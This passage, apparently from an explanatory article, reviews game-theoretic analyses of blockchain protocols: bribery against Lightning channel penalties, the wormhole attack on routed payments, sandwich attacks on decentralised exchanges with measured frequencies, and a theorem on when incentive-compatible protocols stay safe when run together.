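is therefore enough for any timelock of at least three blocks, and Bob no longer has to bid. He does still have to be online to publish the penalty, although a variant of the design removes that requirement too.

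The protection ties up extra money, since a channel that can move 1 coin needs 2 coins locked in it. If Alice is malicious and will also spend her collateral on bribes, she can offer v + c, so c has to be as large as v and the same channel needs 3 coins.

Avarikioti and colleagues get the same bound of half the capacity when there are no myopic miners. With 2 per cent myopic miners and a timelock of 144 blocks, their formula requires collateral of less than 3 per cent of the capacity. Most of the collateral therefore protects against small miners not behaving as the model assumes.

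CRAB protects the penalty but not the hashed timelock contracts inside a channel. *MAD-HTLC* proposed protecting these contracts by letting miners seize the locked coins when somebody cheats. Researchers soon found a reverse-bribing attack on this scheme, and a later design counters it by destroying part of the cheater's deposit.

### One secret, several contracts

Lightning payments often pass through intermediaries, linked by a chain of contracts with the same hash. Suppose Alice pays Dave through Bob. Alice's contract gives Bob 288 blocks to claim, and Bob's contract gives Dave 144. Dave reveals the secret to collect from Bob, who then uses it to collect from Alice. The extra 144 blocks give Bob time to do this.

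Suppose Alice and Dave are secretly working together. Bob would pay at most a sixtieth of the payment in fees, and Dave up to a third. Dave waits until block 121 to reveal the secret.

- Dave has 23 blocks left. A bribe against his claim would have to be 3.2 times his fee, and Bob can't profitably offer more than 3 times, so Dave is safe.
- Bob has 167 blocks left. A bribe against his claim needs to be only 58 times his fee, and Alice can offer almost 60.

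Bob's claim then fails about 3 per cent of the time, and he has already paid Dave. If Bob had known the secret from the start, Alice would have needed a bribe of about 670 times his fee, so his contract is safe on its own. The gap needed between the two deadlines depends on the fees each person would pay in a dispute.

The wormhole attack, mentioned earlier as a theft that leaves no proof, works even if every transaction gets into a block on time. Rain and colleagues describe it for a route with three intermediaries. Suppose Alice sends Bob 100 coins through Cleo, Dan and Eve, who each charge a 1-coin fee, and that Cleo and Eve are colluding.

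1. Bob picks a secret and sends its hash to Alice.
2. Alice locks 103 coins for Cleo, Cleo locks 102 for Dan, Dan locks 101 for Eve, and Eve locks 100 for Bob. Each contract expires earlier than the one before it.
3. Bob reveals the secret to Eve and takes the 100 coins.
4. Eve should now show the secret to Dan and take 101 coins. Instead she sends it privately to Cleo.
5. Cleo shows it to Alice and takes the 103 coins.
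6. Dan's contracts expire. His 101 coins come back to him, and Cleo's 102 go back to Cleo.

Cleo and Eve have received 103 coins and paid out 100, so they keep 3 coins between them instead of 2. Alice and Bob notice nothing wrong, but Dan locked up 101 coins for hours or days and earned nothing.

An analysis of the contract between Dan and Eve alone would not predict this, because Eve gives up 101 coins by not claiming. She does so because it saves Cleo from paying Dan 102. Avarikioti and colleagues prove that the colluders deviate whenever the contract paying the skipped person is worth more than the one that person pays out, which is always the case if the skipped person charges a fee.

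### Sandwiching a trade

On many blockchains, people trade through smart contracts that hold a pool of two coins and raise the price of whichever coin people are buying. The order of trades within a block therefore affects the price each trader gets. Because the price may move before a trade goes through, traders set a slippage tolerance, which sets the worst price they will accept.

In a sandwich attack, someone who sees a pending purchase buys the same coin just before it and sells just after the victim's purchase has pushed the price higher. *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (2022) gives an example in which a trader spends 10 units of one coin and will accept up to 1 per cent fewer of the other coin than expected. The attacker buys exactly enough to push the price to that limit and gains 0.106 units.

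*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a sandwich attack from 10 May 2025. A trader spent 0.83 ether on a coin called RATO and received about 157 million instead of 167 million, almost 6 per cent less. The attacker traded immediately before and after the victim and made about $128. In the paper's data, there were more than 4,400 sandwich attacks a day on average between October 2022 and September 2024.

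The exchange contract follows its rules, and the victim's trade stays within the stated limit. The profit comes from the order of the transactions, which the contract doesn't control. In Avarikioti and colleagues' model, a user who would gain p from a fair trade gains nothing, because any coin-maximising miner earns the fee plus p by sandwiching the trade and only the fee by complying.

The network layer matters here because the user can choose which miners to tell about the trade. If all of them maximise coins, the choice makes no difference. If one always complies, the user should send the trade only to that miner and keep p. This delays the trade, since a miner with 5 per cent of the power finds one block in 20 on average.

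Many users now rely on something similar, sending their trades through private channels. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (*No Place to Hide*, 2026) searched three years of records on six blockchains for sandwich attacks on trades that such measures were supposed to protect. On Ethereum they found 30,607 against privately sent transactions, or about 28 a day. That is far below the 4,400 a day in the earlier data, though the periods differ and the newer count includes only bots that attacked persistently. On Solana, which has no public waiting area for transactions, they found 28 million attacks, which earned the attackers a net profit of $345 million. They found none on Arbitrum or Monad, whose protections resemble those of chains where attacks did occur.

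The leaks came from different layers of the system. On Solana, the evidence pointed first to certain validators and, from 2025, mainly to the applications people used to trade. On Ethereum, some private trades passed through auctions that gave bidders enough information to attack. Another 2,875 probably became public when the network abandoned the block that contained them, and bots sandwiched them 2,576 times while they waited to be included in the chain. A trade sent to an honest block producer can therefore still become public if another producer's block displaces the one containing it.

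### When a combination is safe

Avarikioti and colleagues prove one general positive result. Two incentive-compatible protocols remain incentive-compatible when they run together if

- each participant's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from the two protocols, and
- nothing that people do in the first protocol affects which version of the second they play.

To prove this, suppose a person or coalition gained by deviating from the combined rules. Their total gain is the sum of their gains in the two protocols, so at least one of those gains must be positive. The deviation would then be profitable in that protocol alone, which contradicts the assumption that both are incentive-compatible. For example, a deviator who gains 3 coins in the first protocol and loses 2 in the second could deviate only in the first and gain 3. The theorem also covers two copies of the half-burning protocol,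 so people would go on complying with both.

The second condition fails in the routed payment, where Eve's decision not to show Dan the secret determines what he can do in his other contract. Atomic swaps break the condition on purpose. Two people exchange coins on different blockchains, and when one claims coins on the first chain, the claim reveals the secret the other needs on the second. The condition can also fail by accident. Some exchanges act on prices from an oracle, so a trader may lose money manipulating the oracle but earn more from the trades this triggers. Being able to use other applications' results makes an application more useful, but also puts it outside the theorem.

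The first condition is more plausible, because transactions from unrelated applications don't usually compete for the same coins. But if the last block before two deadlines has room for only one claim, what Ben earns from one protocol depends on what happens in the other. Avarikioti and colleagues expect realistic rules to satisfy the condition and leave it to future work to show which do. An earlier framework by Zappalà and colleagues assumed that hashed timelock contracts are independent as long as people publish them on time, which rules out delays like Dave's.

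Apart from the sandwich example, the model assumes that every message reaches all miners instantly. The assumption that the miners' game has a single equilibrium also becomes harder to meet as the models grow more realistic. The paper only sketches oracles, swaps across blockchains and Ethereum's market for block building.

Another limit of the model is that its layers run one after another, so people using an application can't respond to what has appeared on the blockchain. If Alice publishes two conflicting transactions, Bob has to guess which one miners will put first before he chooses his next move. In reality, he could wait for the next block and look. Avarikioti and colleagues don't know whether a model can allow for this and still keep the application and the blockchain separate.
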